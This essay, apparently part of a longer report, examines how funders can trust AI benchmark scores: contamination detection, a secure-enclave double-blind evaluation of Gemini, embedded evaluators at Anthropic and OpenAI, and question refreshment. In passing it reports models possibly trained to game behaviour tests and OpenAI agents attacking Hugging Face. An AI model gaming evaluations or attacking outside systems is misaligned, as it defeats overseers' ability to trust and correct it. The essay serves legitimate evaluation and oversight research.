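Detecting modest score inflation takes many questions. Suppose a model scores about 80% on 1,000 old questions, and a tester writes 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.8 points, so the tester has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. With 198 questions in each set, as in GPQA Diamond, the tester would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points.

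Testing a model on new questions shows whether it memorised answers, but not whether it practised only one kind of problem. A model trained on thousands of invented school maths problems would do well on GSM1k and deserve its score, because it would have learned school maths. A funder that took the score as a sign of general reasoning would still be misled.

### Keeping the questions from the model's owner

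New questions stay new only if developers don't see them. When a tester sends a question to a private model, it arrives on the developer's servers as readable text. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that contracts and promises not to log the questions have long kept them confidential at Google. A tester can't easily check whether such promises are kept. The tester could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but would need the model's weights, which developers guard closely.

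In August 2026 Google and several partners published a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite meant to keep both the questions and the weights secret. The main evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and it used reserve prompts from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Both tests used a secure enclave, a protected environment designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its memory.

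MINT Research describes the technical report. The procedure worked roughly like this:

1. Google and AVERI each supplied code, one to run the model and the other to handle the evaluation. Either side could hide parts that contained trade secrets. Software from the non-profit OpenMined was designed to limit the hidden parts to approved functions that could not send data over the network.
2. Both sides approved the code and agreed who would receive the results.
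3. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed record of the code it was running.
4. The weights and the questions entered the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answered the questions there.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

If every step works, the evaluator knows that the agreed code ran and its questions did not leak, and Google knows that nobody copied Gemini. The partners published the method but no score, so the public learned nothing new about how safe the model was.

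AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of Gemini's code was too hard to convert into the approved form, so, according to the technical report, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. Outsiders have validated the build process, but they cannot rebuild a particular version to check that it matches, because the process uses Google's private keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation. AVERI therefore had much better protection than a promise not to keep logs, but it would have struggled to detect tampering if Google had been determined to subvert its own cloud.

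Keeping the questions secret also does not prove that the model tested in the enclave is the one customers use, which was the problem with Llama 4's leaderboard score. A funder would need to check this separately, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights with one from the released model.

The check adds less than 5% to the computing required. Most of the expense is in legal agreements and code review. The pilot used Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and ran on a single GPU. The partners have not yet done this with a model that needs a cluster of GPUs.

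### Evaluators inside the company

Even when a test is secret, the tester sees only the model's answers. Artificial Analysis had no access to Motif's training data, but someone at Motif could have looked at it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra describes the same difficulty with tests of whether models behave as their developers intend, because outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the test.

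By the summer of 2026, evaluators were doing some work inside AI companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August, according to MINT Research. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI too. These evaluators mostly examine claims about safety, but a funder would need similar access to find out how a developer achieved a benchmark score.

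Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

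METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out three weeks after that announcement, but under broader redaction terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept its main conclusions and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

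Outsiders with access to only one company also cannot answer every question about its benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation was that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Access to Anthropic alone could not settle that, because the answer depends on how its rivals trained their models.

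In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. METR, for example, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

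Two of the assessors published the clearest accounts of OpenAI's terms: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
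| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Main limit on publishing | Required redactions | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can it discuss the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

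OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will give its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise because none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's staff are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

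The restriction on employees matters because a developer's records may not show why it chose its training data. An engineer could explain that in a few minutes, but she is less likely to if her employer has to be told about the conversation.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a company may be lenient with it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for their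 ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about the dangers of AI.

METR tries to stay independent partly through its funding. It relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI except computing and office space.

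METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evaluator Lucas Sato defended METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5, writing that OpenAI's redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company's review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

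These replies address payment better than they address METR's dependence on access. METR can do without Anthropic's free computing, but after a harsh report it could lose the desks and laptops it needs for its work. Its donors presumably value that access too. Gyges's complaint about staffing also has some merit. METR's work for the November report took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's time.

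*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits, which seems to let them choose their auditors.

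A public funder could avoid much of this by paying the evaluator directly and requiring grantees to give it access. South Korea's ministry already chose who tested its four teams. But a ministry that has spent tens of billions of won on a model may also want good results, so letting the evaluator publish without the ministry's approval would help.

### How often the questions must change

A funder needs new questions whenever developers may have seen the old ones. Once questions are published, it should assume that any later model may have trained on them. If it tests models on the developers' own servers, it needs a new set for each round, but it can give every competitor the same set if it tests them all at about the same time. A contest with a round every six months, like South Korea's, would then need two sets a year.

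If each question costs $300 to write and check, two sets of 1,000 a year would cost $600,000, far less than the 40 billion won (well over $20 million) that each Korean team's GPUs cost for six months. Questions that challenge the best models could cost far more, because few people can write them or mark the answers. The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that saving money on checking is a mistake.

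An enclave would let the funder reuse its questions, but a developer can still learn something from the scores. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of its model and keeps the one that scores highest, luck could raise its score by up to about 2.5 points on a test of 1,000 questions. The funder should limit how many versions it will score.

Replacing the questions makes results harder to compare, because a new set is never exactly as difficult as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new version of a popular image recognition test by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, though their ranking changed little. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models had not been tuned to the old ones.

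A change in difficulty matters little in a contest where every team takes the same test. But if the pass mark is fixed at 80, a model that only just passed the old test would fail a new one that is 4 points harder.

The funder can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both sets of questions to reference models whose training ended before either set existed. Suppose these models average 60% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones, while a newer model falls from 80% to 72%. The new questions seem to be about 4 points harder, so inflation might explain the other 4 points or so of the newer model's drop. This assumes that strong and weak models lose the same number of points on a harder test. In Recht and colleagues' study the stronger models lost fewer, so this estimate of inflation could be too low.

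Reference models also become less useful as tests get harder, since a model from several years ago may score little better than chance. The funder could instead repeat a few secret questions in every set to link one year's results to the next, but each time it sends them to a developer's servers, the developer has another chance to keep a copy.
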